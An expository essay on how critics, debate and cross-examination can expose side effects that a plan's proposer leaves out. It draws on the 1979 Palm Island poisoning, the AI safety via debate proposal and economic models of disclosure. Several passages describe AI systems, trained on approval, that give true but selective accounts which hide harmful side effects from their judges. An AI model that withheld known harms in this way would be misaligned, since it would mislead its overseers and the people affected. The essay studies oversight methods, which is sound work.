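# Using adversarial critics and cross-examination to expose the omitted side effects of plans

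## Omitted side effects and the ways to expose them

A side effect of a plan is a consequence of carrying it out that is not part of the plan's stated goal. For example, when blue-green algae (cyanobacteria) bloom in a reservoir, the managers can kill them with copper sulfate to make the water safe to drink. But copper sulfate bursts the algal cells, which in some species releases toxins into the water. An adviser who recommends the treatment and says only that it kills the bloom has said nothing false, but has left out the toxins, which the people drinking the water would most want to know about.

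The proposer, the person or AI system that puts forward a plan, usually knows more about it than the judge who has to decide on it. One old remedy is to bring in a critic, who points out what is wrong with the proposal or missing from it, or an opponent, who can argue against the plan or question the proposer about it. Courts have long worked this way, and AI safety researchers have proposed versions of it for AI systems whose plans are too complicated for people to check unaided.

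### The Palm Island outbreak

The reservoir plan has a real precedent. In 1979 a hepatitis-like illness broke out on Great Palm Island, northeast of Townsville in Queensland. *Algal toxins or copper poisoning* (Prociv, 2004) reports that 138 children and 10 adults fell ill, all of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander descent, many with dehydration and bloody diarrhoea. The islanders' water came from Solomon Dam, where local staff had treated a bloom with copper sulfate.

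Most later accounts attribute the illness to an algal toxin. Researchers isolated and tested strains of the two main kinds of algae in the water. According to the review *Cyanobacterial Toxins of the Laurentian Great Lakes*, the *Anabaena* strain was harmless, but the *Cylindrospermopsis* strain killed mice within hours of injection, chiefly by destroying the liver. Until the outbreak, specialists had presumed that *Cylindrospermopsis* was not toxic. Chemists worked out the structure of its toxin, cylindrospermopsin, in 1992. *As We Drink and Breathe*, a review of the health effects of such toxins, treats it as settled that the copper burst the cells, which then released the toxin. *Global Occurrence of Cyanotoxins in Drinking Water Systems* also links the illness to the bloom and its toxin.

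Prociv thinks copper was the more plausible cause. He came to the case while studying a parasite of flying foxes, ruled the parasite out, and in 1985 contacted the staff who had overseen the treatment. They knew the estimate of the water volume had probably been far too high, because the dam was very low that year. The dose was therefore excessive, but they assumed this meant "erring on the safe side". A local resident with a dinghy had been told to spread the copper salt around the dam, but instead dumped all of it directly over the outlet pipe for the island's drinking water.

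Nobody can now settle the matter. The original investigators identified no causative agent, and Prociv concedes that without laboratory confirmation of copper poisoning the cause "must remain speculative". The evidence for the toxin theory is also incomplete, because D’Anglada and Strong (2015), in *Drinking Water Health Advisory for the Cyanobacterial Toxin Cylindrospermopsin*, found no reliable data on how much toxin the people who fell ill had swallowed. Metcalf and Codd (2020), in *Co-Occurrence of Cyanobacteria and Cyanotoxins with Other Environmental Health Hazards*, seem to give the fairest reading. They see strong evidence that the toxin contributed, but treat the bloom as only one possible cause and leave open whether copper contributed too.

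On either theory the treatment probably did harm. But *Cylindrospermopsin* (2011), part of the drinking-water guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, reports that this toxin is often free in the water while the bloom is still growing, so some of it may have reached the taps even without the copper.

The general danger is now well known. NHMRC urges caution with algae-killing chemicals once a bloom has developed, because toxin is easier to remove while it is still inside the cells than once it has dissolved. The World Health Organization (2020) notes that most of the reported injuries that drew attention to algal toxins in drinking water involved inappropriate treatment, such as applying copper sulfate to an established bloom. A competent critic today would find the problem in an afternoon, but in 1979 finding it would have required knowledge of *Cylindrospermopsis*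 that specialists did not have.

### How a true description misleads

Suppose the proposer can choose among several plans and several true descriptions of each, and does better the more the judge likes the description. Mentioning burst cells makes the copper plan less attractive, and leaving them out doesn't make the rest of the description false. So unless the judge penalizes the proposer for omissions, the true description it likes most will tend to leave out harmful side effects.

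The choice among plans is biased in the same direction. In an invented example, the copper treatment has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 8 from the toxin. The rival plan, drawing water from a depth with less algae, has a benefit of 6 and an obvious nuisance of 1. The rival wins by 5 to 2 if all the effects are disclosed, but copper wins by 10 to 5 if the toxin goes unmentioned. Selecting plans by their appeal therefore favors those whose harms are easy to leave out, and the harder the proposer searches for a plan the judge will like, the more such plans it may find.

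A planner can omit side effects without meaning to deceive anyone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of AI training, argues that a system trained on people's ratings may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people rate best, so it can mislead without intending to. This argument rests on how the training works, not on measurements, but it also applies to a consultant whose contracts depend on pleasing clients.

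The remedy still depends heavily on what the proposer knew. A proposer who knows that the cells will burst, and writes that the treatment adds no toxin to the water, is lying. A proposer who knows this and writes only "copper sulfate will kill the bloom" has made a withheld omission, which means leaving out a known consequence. If the proposer writes the same sentence but sincerely believes the species is harmless, as specialists did before 1979, the plan contains an unforeseen omission, a consequence left out because the proposer did not think of it.

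A plan reads the same whether its proposer withheld a side effect or never thought of it. If the judge asks, "Do you know of anything in this plan that could make people ill?", a proposer who has been withholding the toxin must disclose it, refuse to answer or lie, and each of those is riskier than staying silent was. But a proposer who never thought of the toxin will honestly say no, and the judge still won't know about it. Penalties for concealment don't expose unforeseen side effects either, so the judge needs another source of knowledge to find them.

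On Prociv's account, the Palm Island staff knew that the dose was too high but did not see that this was dangerous. If someone had asked them about dangers, they might truthfully have reported none. A question about the dose would have revealed that it was too high.

### Critics, debates and questions

The simplest method is to have a critic list the plan's flaws. The proposer submits the reservoir plan, the critic writes down whatever is wrong or missing, and the judge reads both before approving the plan, rejecting it or sending it back. OpenAI's 2018 research announcement, *AI safety via debate*, describes asking the AI system that proposed an action, or a separate one, to point out the action's flaws.

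Objections can be wrong too. A critic may raise a false alarm, an objection that names a problem the plan does not have, and the judge may know too little to tell. In the paper behind the announcement, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observe that a flaw can have a flaw of its own, which somebody then has to point out, and so on down. Their answer is to let the exchange run. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge picks the winner:

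1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.

The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The systems play many such games in training, which is meant to teach them to open with answers that survive attack. Once trained, they can answer without debating.

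Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska. Her rival, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins. A late passport is an obstacle rather than a side effect, but a debate would expose a side effect in the same way, because Alice has a strong incentive to raise problems with Bali that Bob has no reason to mention.

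The example also shows why the judge should not end the debate as soon as they feel ready to decide. The judge might have felt ready after hearing "Bali", and again after hearing about the passport. Irving and colleagues end the debate when one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind.

A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge learns only a limited amount about side effects. Alice picks her strongest objection to Bali, and if Bob can answer it, that is some evidence that he could have answered the weaker ones. This inference depends on Alice picking well. Even when she does, the judge ends up with a verdict on Bali but no list of its drawbacks. A critic's list is more useful to someone who wants to know those drawbacks, perhaps to repair the plan.

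In cross-examination, one party's opponent asks questions to test what that party said or left out, while in judge-led questioning the judge chooses what to ask. In both, the questioner finds a point where the description lacks detail, asks about it, and follows up if the answer is vague. For the reservoir, useful questions would be what happens to the contents of the dead cells, how much water the dam holds this month, and who will spread the copper salt and where. The questioner needs to know only that these things are worth asking about, not the answers, whereas a critic who writes objections needs to know more.

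There is a little informal evidence that questioning makes lying harder. OpenAI staff played a game in which two people described a photograph to a judge who couldn't see it. One truthfully said it showed a cat, for example, while the other claimed it showed a dog. The honest player tended to win. The staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to keep the game fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. OpenAI gives no tally of the games. This difficulty is also specific to lying, since a proposer who omits a side effect they didn't foresee has no false story to keep consistent.

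### What has to go right

For an omission to surface and do the judge any good, four conditions must all hold:

- Someone other than the proposer is able to find it.
- That person or system gains by raising it.
- They can show it to the judge.
- The judge gives it the right weight.

The toxin at Palm Island failed the first condition, since hardly anyone could have suspected a species that specialists thought harmless. The dosing error failed the second for a long time. Prociv published his copper hypothesis in 1987 but withheld the details about the dose and the dinghy until 2004 to protect local technicians. He had a decent reason to withhold them, but rewards can encourage critics to disclose what they find. A zero-sum reward is meant to do this by rewarding each debater for the other's mistakes.

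Showing relies on verifiable evidence, which a party can hide but cannot fake, so the judge can trust it once it is revealed. Irving and colleagues remark that two people cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their experiment also relied on verifiable evidence. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. For example, a dishonest debater who wants a 5 to pass for a 6 reveals genuine pixels from the curve at the bottom, and the honest debater responds with pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank. When both debaters had to name their digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when given six random pixels. The experiment is close to a pure test of withheld omissions, but it does not test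 unforeseen ones because both debaters saw the whole image.

WHO's *Cyanobacterial toxins* (2020), a background document for its water guidelines, reports no evidence that any of the known algal toxins changes the taste or smell of water, so a critic who suspects one in drinking water needs a laboratory to test for it.

The fourth condition can fail in two ways. A judge may dismiss the toxin, or may cancel the treatment because of it without considering that an untreated bloom also releases toxin as it declines. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may improve the decisions of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it.

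The judge is properly informed only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the previous ones do, the judge is properly informed about 41% of the time.

### What a critic's silence is worth

Often the critic reads the plan and raises nothing. How much should that reassure the judge? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. Let *p* be the chance of a serious omission before the critic reads the plan, *c* the share of serious omissions that the critic catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of plans without a serious omission to which the critic objects anyway. Then

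P(omission | silence) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose *p* is 10% and *f* is 20%. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 have a serious omission and 900 do not.

| Share of omissions the critic catches | Silent on plans with an omission | Silent on plans without one | Chance of an omission after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 20 in 740, about 3% |
| 30% | 70 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 70 in 790, about 9% |

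The risk that a plan omits a side effect falls by almost three quarters when the better critic raises no objection, but barely changes when the weaker one raises none. A critic that caught only 20% of omissions would object to good and bad plans at the same rate, so its silence would provide no information.

A critic's catch rate depends on how many omissions it notices and how many of those it mentions. A critic that notices 75% of omissions and mentions 40% of those has a catch rate of 30%, the same as one that notices 30% and mentions them all. A judge therefore cannot tell from a critic's silence alone whether it missed an omission or had a motive to keep quiet. A second critic helps only to the extent that its misses are independent of the first one's.

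A single catch rate can also hide a difference between the two kinds of omission. Suppose half of the 100 serious omissions are withheld and half are unforeseen. The critic catches 80% of the withheld ones but only 30% of the unforeseen ones, because it learned from much the same sources as the proposer. It therefore misses 10 withheld omissions and 35 unforeseen ones, so nearly four in five of those it misses are side effects the proposer never thought of either.

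## Economic theory: when a rival reveals what the proposer left out

Economists began to model withheld information around 1980, often with a seller who knows the quality of the goods and a buyer who does not. These models assume that the evidence can be verified. When it can, a judge can sometimes learn the whole truth from a biased proposer, even without a critic.

### One proposer and a skeptical judge

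Suppose a laboratory has measured how much toxin the copper treatment would release, on a scale from 0 to 10, with each figure equally likely. The proposer holds the certified report and can show it or withhold it. The judge knows the report exists, and the proposer does better when the judge thinks the figure is lower.

1. If every proposer kept quiet, the judge would expect the average figure, 5. A proposer whose figure is 4 or less gains by showing it.
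2. Silence then comes only from proposers with figures of 5 to 10, so the judge takes it to mean 7.5. Those with a 5, 6 or 7 now gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence now means 8, 9 or 10, and the judge expects 9. The proposer with an 8 shows it.
4. That leaves 9 and 10, with an average of 9.5, so the proposer with a 9 shows it too. Anyone still silent must have a 10.

Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want. Being well informed is hard, because a judge who has never heard of algal toxins will not wonder why the plan doesn't mention them. In laboratory experiments, people also tend to be less skeptical of silence than unraveling requires.

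Unraveling stops early if the proposer may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the firm's earnings. In the kind of model that economists now trace to Dye, the manager may not have the information and, if so, cannot prove this. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows that the product is bad keeps quiet, and the buyer, who can't tell this silence from an inconclusive test, thinks somewhat better of the product than it deserves.

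Unforeseen omissions make withheld ones harder to detect. When many proposers don't know about the toxin, one who does can plausibly claim not to. A rule requiring a toxin test with every reservoir plan would reduce both kinds of omission, since proposers would learn of the danger and could no longer plead ignorance.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news about a firm from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, they must have been withholding it. Similarly, a proposer who answers a newspaper story about toxins with a month-old test showing a moderate level reveals that it left the test out deliberately.

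### When some party wants each fact known

A rival can make the judge's skepticism unnecessary. The central result of Milgrom and Roberts, as summarized in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), is that full revelation is the only equilibrium if in each state of the world some party wants that state known. A state is a complete description of the relevant facts, and an equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which no party could do better by changing only its own behavior.

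Suppose the judge ends up with a mistaken belief about the reservoir. Some party wants the judge to know the truth and can show the evidence at no cost, so it would do better to speak up. Any pattern of behavior that leaves the judge mistaken is therefore unstable. If two parties have strictly opposed interests, every mistake that helps one hurts the other, which will then correct it.

This argument does not require the judge to draw conclusions from silence, so it works even for an unsophisticated judge. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes such a judge as one who becomes informed only by receiving information. But the argument has three premises, and the reservoir plan can violate each of them.

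The rivals must know the same facts. At Palm Island, a hired critic would probably have shared the specialists' belief that *Cylindrospermopsis* was harmless. As for the dosing error, the staff knew that the estimate of the water volume was unreliable, but an outsider would not have known. A critic today could find the toxin problem in the published literature but might still not know how low the dam was.

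Showing the evidence must also be free. If laboratory tests for a toxin cost more than the critic gains by winning, the critic won't pay for them and the judge won't hear about the toxin.

The premise about opposed interests is easy to misjudge, because firms competing for the same contract may want to hide the same side effect. If the copper contractor's rival sells a deeper water intake, the rival wins if the judge learns about burst cells. But if the rival sells a different algae-killing chemical that also bursts the cells, neither firm wants the judge to think about toxins. The two may compete fiercely over price and speed, yet both will leave out the toxins without any agreement to do so. A judge who wants a particular kind of side effect exposed therefore needs a critic who gains from exposing that kind.

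### Paying people to search

Milgrom and Roberts deal with evidence that the parties already have, but someone has to search for unforeseen side effects. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans can be easier to motivate to search than one neutral investigator.

In the model by Beniers and colleagues, the judge can move policy in one direction or the other, or leave it alone. For the reservoir, that might mean expanding an existing copper program, scrapping it, or keeping it as it is. Evidence may exist for expanding, for scrapping, for both, or for neither. The judge can write a contract that pays the investigator according to the decision, but not one that pays for good evidence, because an outsider could not verify whether the investigator had delivered it.

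When pay depends on the decision, a neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides is paid the same as one who finds nothing, because the evidence cancels out and leads to the same decision. An investigator who has already found a good argument for expanding the program can only lose by looking for arguments against it.

Suppose each search takes a day and finds evidence 40% of the time. The advocate for scrapping wins if they find evidence and the advocate for expanding does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A reward of about 4.2 days' wages for winning therefore just covers the day's work on average. With two advocates, the judge pays an average total of two days' wages.

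Suppose one investigator chooses in advance whether to search one side or both. Searching one side leads to a change of policy 40% of the time, and searching both raises the chance only to 48%. The reward for a change must be 12.5 days' wages to make those eight percentage points worth a second day's work, so the judge pays six days' wages on average for two days of searching. If each search succeeded at least half the time, searching the second side would not raise the chance of a change, and no reward for a change would motivate the investigator to do it.

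A proposer who has to list the drawbacks of its own plan is in much the same position as the neutral investigator. Even if it hides nothing, it may do the job badly, because every drawback it finds makes the plan less likely to be accepted. The argument assumes that the judge can't reward evidence directly. A judge who can check each reported side effect, and reward the proposer for the real ones, needs partisans less.

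Beniers and colleagues add a reason for the critic to go second. When two advocates search over the same period, one may find evidence early. The other can then at best restore the status quo, so the judge must reward that outcome too, and will sometimes pay an advocate who has done nothing. If the critic starts only after the proposer has finished, the judge can base the critic's pay on what the proposer found. In the example above, once the proposer has made a case for expanding the program, it would be enough to pay the critic 2.5 days' wages if the program stays as it is. The drawback is that the decision takes longer, or the advocates search less in the same time.

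Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, model experts who put effort into finding evidence, can hide what they find, and care only about what the judge ends up believing. Adding an expert, even one on the opposing side, makes each expert search less. The judge may therefore be better off with one well-informed partisan than with two who know less.

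An expert benefits from a search only if it finds favorable evidence to show. If the expert presents nothing, the judge becomes suspicious. But an expert who expects the facts to be favorable also expects a second expert's evidence to correct some of that suspicion, so the first expert has less to lose by not searching.

The two results differ mainly in what motivates the searchers. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the judge commits to rewards that depend on the decision, mostly for agents with no stake of their own. Kartik and colleagues study experts who already have a stake and receive no such payment, like lobby groups or companies seeking approval for a drug. A hired critic fits the first case and a business rival is closer to the second, so adding a second business rival may not lead the first to put more effort into searching.

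### When showing evidence has a cost

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), Kartik, Lee and Suen instead take the parties' chances of having evidence as given and ask what each will disclose. The answer depends on whether disclosing or concealing is more costly.

In the model the judge wants to know whether a statement is true, say that the plan is safe. Let β be the probability the judge gives it in the end. A party's payoff is

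*b*β − *c* if it shows its evidence, and *b*β if it stays silent.

For the proposer, *b* is 1, and for an opposed critic it is −1. The number *c* is the net cost of showing evidence. Legal review, laboratory fees and lost trade secrets make it positive. It is negative if hiding evidence is more expensive than showing it, for example because someone may later discover the concealment. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

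Each party has evidence with probability *p*. Each piece of evidence has a value *s*, the belief it would produce on its own, so a report that would make a reader 70% confident of safety has *s* = 0.7. The parties' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, as with separate tests of the same water. A proposer shows evidence with *s* above some threshold and hides the rest.

What should the judge believe after silence? Let π be the judge's belief at the start, *F* the share of possible evidence that falls below the threshold, and *m* the average value of that evidence. Then

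belief after silence = [(1 − *p*)π + *pFm*] / (1 − *p* + *pF*).

In an example where the judge's prior is 0.5, half of proposers have evidence, and they hide it if it falls in the worst 40%, where its average value is 0.3. Out of 1,000 proposers, 500 have no evidence and 200 hide what they have, so the judge's belief after silence is (500 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.3) / 700, or about 0.44. Silence lowers the judge's belief only slightly because five in seven silent proposers have no evidence to hide. If 90% of proposers had evidence and still hid the worst 40%, the judge's belief after silence would be about 0.34, and some of those hiding evidence would do better to disclose it.

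At the threshold, the proposer is indifferent between showing evidence and staying silent. Showing evidence is worth *s* − *c* and silence is worth the judge's belief after it, so for a single party the threshold equals that belief plus *c*. If showing evidence is free, the proposer in the example shows everything above 0.44. The threshold is above the judge's belief after silence when showing evidence has a cost, and below it when concealing evidence does.

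### How a second party changes the first one's choice

The effect of a second party follows from a theorem about belief. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief closer to their own, on average. So a proposer who thinks the judge has become too suspicious will expect outside evidence to help their case, while one who knows the judge is too trusting will expect it to hurt it.

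In a simplified case, suppose a second source has a 50% chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing. A silent proposer then expects the judge's belief to end up, on average, halfway between the proposer's own belief and 0.44, the judge's belief after silence. The table holds 0.44 fixed and subtracts any costs.

| Cost | Value of the evidence | Payoff from showing it | Payoff from silence, alone | Payoff from silence, with a second source |
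|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 for disclosing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 for concealing | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

If neither disclosing nor concealing is costly, a second source does not change the proposer's threshold for speaking, because it narrows the gap between the judge's belief and the proposer's but cannot reverse it. If disclosing is costly, some proposers who would have spoken if they were the only source now keep quiet and rely on the other source. If concealing is costly, some proposers who would have kept quiet now speak, because the truth may come out anyway and the benefit of silence no longer covers its cost.

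Kartik and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds when the second source is another party that chooses whether to disclose its evidence, whether it is the first party's ally or opponent. The judge always gains from the second party if neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, or if only concealing does. If disclosing has a cost, the judge gains the second party's evidence but loses some of the first party's, and the loss can be larger than the gain.

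The paper includes an example in which an opponent makes the judge worse off. The judge's prior is 0.5. Each party has evidence 80% of the time, and showing it subtracts 0.36 from that party's payoff. The evidence is conclusive in 30% of cases. Otherwise it is a hint that points the right way 70% of the time and would move the judge's belief to 0.7 or 0.3.

A proposer on its own shows favorable hints, because showing one yields 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, while silence would leave the judge's belief at only 0.31. With an opponent present, silence is worth at least 0.3414 to a proposer holding such a hint, slightly more than 0.34, so it keeps quiet. The opponent withholds its hints for the same reason, so the judge sees only conclusive evidence. The judge's average squared error rises from 0.1864 with one party to 0.19 with two, compared with 0.25 without evidence.

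The harm is very small, and the numbers were chosen to produce it. But when each party has to pay to make its case, the parties stop reporting hints, and warnings about side effects often start as hints, such as a sick animal or a bad experience at another dam.

Raising the cost can even reduce this judge's error. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one party hides everything and the other shows its hints again, which brings the error back down to 0.1864.

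When disclosing is costly, a critic who is more likely to have evidence makes the proposer disclose less, even if the proposer speaks first.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that payoffs rise in a straight line with the judge's belief. With some curved payoffs, the effects of the two costs reverse. A proposer that cares only about winning approval doesn't fit this assumption, because it benefits from a change in the judge's belief only if the decision changes too.

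The other assumption is that the parties' evidence is independent. If opponents may hold the same evidence, each discloses strictly less than it would alone, even when disclosure is free. A critic who had seen a bad report would have produced it, so the critic's silence makes the judge less suspicious of the proposer's silence.

This loss may be small, though. Suppose possible reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proposer has the report 80% of the time and the critic 20%. The proposer shows any report above about 0.31 when alone, but only those above 0.33 when facing the critic. Adding the critic therefore lowers the chance that the judge sees a report between those values from 80% to 20%, but raises the chance for all worse reports from zero to 20%. Milgrom and Roberts avoid the problem by assuming that the rivals are certain to know the facts.

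### What this means for a critic's pay

Disclosing a side effect is costly for a critic who has to collect samples and write a report, so hiring a second critic on the same terms may lead both to report only their strongest findings. The judge can avoid this by paying for documented side effects. In the model's payoffs, a bonus for showing evidence is equivalent to a penalty for hiding it. If a toxin test costs the critic the equivalent of 0.10 and the judge pays 0.15 for the result, the net cost is −0.05. Each critic then has more reason to disclose when the other does. The judge would have to check the findings before paying, or critics would have a reason to report false side effects.

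Penalties for concealment may discourage a proposer from hiding side effects it knows about, but they may also leave more side effects undiscovered. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, show that a party who must reveal everything it finds has no incentive to search, because the effects of good and bad news on the judge's belief cancel out on average. A party with more freedom to hide evidence can end up revealing more, because it searches more and the judge becomes more suspicious of silence. For example, a contractor who faces a heavy fine for hiding a toxin test can avoid the fine by never ordering the test. The judge may do better to require the test or pay somebody else to run it.

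### When rivals choose the tests

In another group of models, the parties choose tests before anyone knows the results, which everyone then sees. Nobody can hide a bad result, but a party can choose a test that is unlikely to produce one.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show how rivalry can backfire. In their example, two companies each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy a drug only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each company can choose whether to test its own drug.

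If neither company tests its drug, each sells to 25% of patients, and the demanding half buys nothing. If both test, each sells to 34%. But a company that tests alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, because the less demanding patients buy the untested drug whenever the tested one fails for them. Not testing is better for each company whatever the other does, so neither tests and patients learn nothing. Two companies that coordinated to maximize their joint sales would test both drugs.

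The outcome changes if each company can test the other's drug. Each then wants to expose its rival's failures, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this into a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness, which holds if each party, whatever the others do, can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. Competition then cannot leave the judge with less information than collusion would, although without the condition it does for some preferences the parties might have. The condition is not met if a critic may read the reservoir plan but may not sample the water.

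*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that when the parties are strictly opposed, the judge typically learns the full truth in every equilibrium. In the model, the parties' payoffs sum to zero whatever the judge believes, and each party runs a separate test, with results that are independent once the truth is fixed.

For example, a judge might start with a 0.5 probability that the plan is good and approve it at 0.6 or above. Either side can order a test that settles the question, so each can secure a 50% chance of winning. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better in equilibrium.

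Suppose the proposer tries anyway, with a lenient test that passes every safe plan and two-thirds of unsafe ones. A pass raises the judge's belief that the plan is safe to exactly 0.6, so without a critic the judge approves 83% of plans. The critic responds with a harsh test that flags every unsafe plan and 90% of safe ones. When a plan passes the first test but is flagged by the second, the judge's belief falls to about 0.57 and the judge rejects it. Approvals fall to 5%. The proposer would have done far better to reveal whether each plan was safe, and a proposer could undercut a critic in the same way if the critic's test left room for doubt.

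The exception is a pair of states between which every party's payoff changes linearly with the judge's belief. A test's expected effect on that belief is always zero, so with linear payoffs no party expects to gain or lose from further testing, and the judge may never learn which state is true. Kartik and colleagues assume linear payoffs. A proposer in their model still has a reason to show good evidence, because it already knows what the evidence is, but it would have no reason to order a test whose result it could not predict.

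A judge who only approves or rejects a plan will typically learn enough to make the right choice, but perhaps no more. If burst algal cells and leftover copper would each justify rejecting the plan, the judge may learn that one of them is present without learning which. Someone who wants to repair the plan would still have to find out which problem it has.

Ravindran and Cui also assume that tests are free and that the parties have many to choose from. When only a few tests are available, adding an opponent can reduce what the judge learns. A version of the result still holds when each party has just one kind of test, provided it can repeat the test without limit and the test meets a mild technical condition. This version would cover a dispute over how many patients to enroll in a drug trial. It would not help with a side effect that the available test cannot detect. For example, repeatedly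 measuring the copper in a reservoir would tell the parties nothing about the toxin.

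## Models of cross-examination and judge-led questioning

In the models so far, the judge learns from what the parties show and from their silence, but nobody asks questions. Courts add questioning, and lawyers have long disagreed about its value. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The legal historian John Langbein dismissed this in 1985 as "nothing more than an article of faith", and Judge Marvin Frankel complained that a skilled cross-examiner can "make a truthful witness look like a liar". Wigmore himself had warned, soon after the line quoted above, that a lawyer can make truth look like falsehood.

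Neither side of the debate over cross-examination had much theory or evidence. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Cross-examination Using Bayesian Networks* notes that philosophers and legal scholars have seldom studied cross-examination, and that some of its critics rely on psychological evidence that memories are easy to manipulate. That evidence concerns witnesses who are sincerely wrong. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, instead model a party who knows an unwelcome fact and leaves it out.

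### What the questioner is trying to show

Fluet and Lanzi write about a plaintiff and a defendant, but their model fits a proposer who needs approval for a plan and a critic who opposes the plan. The proposer bears the burden of proof, so the judge rejects the plan unless the evidence shows that it is more likely than not to be safe.

1. The proposer and the critic each decide how hard to search. A party whose search succeeds finds all the evidence there is, which may be one piece or two. The first piece is informative but fallible. The second, if it exists, settles the matter.
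2. The evidence is verifiable, and each party shows only what it likes. A proposer with a favorable first piece and an unfavorable second one shows only the first. A critic who has found the unfavorable piece shows it and wins.
3. If the proposer has shown only a favorable first piece and the critic has shown nothing, the critic cross-examines the proposer.
4. If the rules allow it, the proposer's own side then asks questions to repair the damage, which is redirect examination.
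5. The judge, who has heard all the questions and answers, decides.

The questions in steps 3 and 4 are about whether the proposer is hiding a second piece of evidence, not whether the plan is safe. Similarly, DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) see the main goal of real cross-examination as producing higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust the testimony.

Fluet and Lanzi assume that questioning can never settle whether the proposer withheld something. If it could, no proposer would try to withhold anything. The limits on questioning represent the examiner's limited skill and time and the complexity of the case. The proposer answers truthfully but only answers the questions asked, so the questioner controls how much detail comes out.

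### Why hostile questioning may not reduce errors

Suppose a reservoir plan is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The proposer has run a small trial, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. In 40% of cases, the proposer also has a full laboratory study, which is always right. The critic has neither the trial nor the study.

Out of 1,000 such plans, the proposer presents a favorable trial and nothing else for 340. Of these plans, 240 are safe. Another 60 are unsafe because the trial was wrong and there was no study to correct it. The last 40 are unsafe and the proposer is hiding the study that says so. The judge's belief that such a plan is safe is therefore 0.24/0.34, or about 0.71. Without questioning, the judge approves all 340 and is wrong about 100 of them, an error rate of 0.10 across the 1,000 plans. (The judge also rejects 60 safe plans whose only trial came out badly, but questioning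 doesn't change that.)

Now suppose the critic questions the proposer about the trial and compares the answers with the records. Candid proposers' answers have no discrepancies 80% of the time, one 15% of the time, and two or more 5% of the time. For proposers who are hiding a study, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Discrepancies | Safe plans | Unsafe plans, no study | Unsafe plans, study hidden |
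|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 48 | 4 |
| One | 36 | 9 | 12 |
| Two or more | 12 | 3 | 24 |

The critic tries to get as many plans rejected as possible, so it shows that a discrepancy exists and stops there. By that standard, 90% of withholders and 20% of candid proposers fail. Between them, they proposed 48 safe plans and 48 unsafe ones. Since a plan in this group is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the proposer bears the burden of proof, the judge rejects them all. The judge now wrongly approves 52 plans and wrongly rejects 48, so there are still 100 errors.

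The totals match because the critic counts as many answers as failures as it can while the judge is still willing to reject. At that limit, the judge gains nothing by rejecting. Fluet and Lanzi prove that this holds generally in their model. If the parties' searches stay the same, cross-examination alone moves errors from one side to the other without reducing them.

Redirect examination breaks the tie. The proposer's side asks how many discrepancies there were, a question that a careful cross-examiner avoids. Of the 57 proposers with a single discrepancy, 36 have safe plans and 21 have unsafe ones, so the judge now approves all 57. The judge still rejects only those with two or more discrepancies, who make up 60% of withholders and 5% of candid proposers. The judge now wrongly approves 73 plans and wrongly rejects 12, for a total of 85 errors and an error rate of 0.085, even though redirect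 has led the judge to approve 12 proposers who were hiding a study.

Let α be the share of candid proposers who fail and β the share of withholders who fail. If the judge rejects every plan whose proposer fails, then

errors per 1,000 plans = 100 + 180α − 40β.

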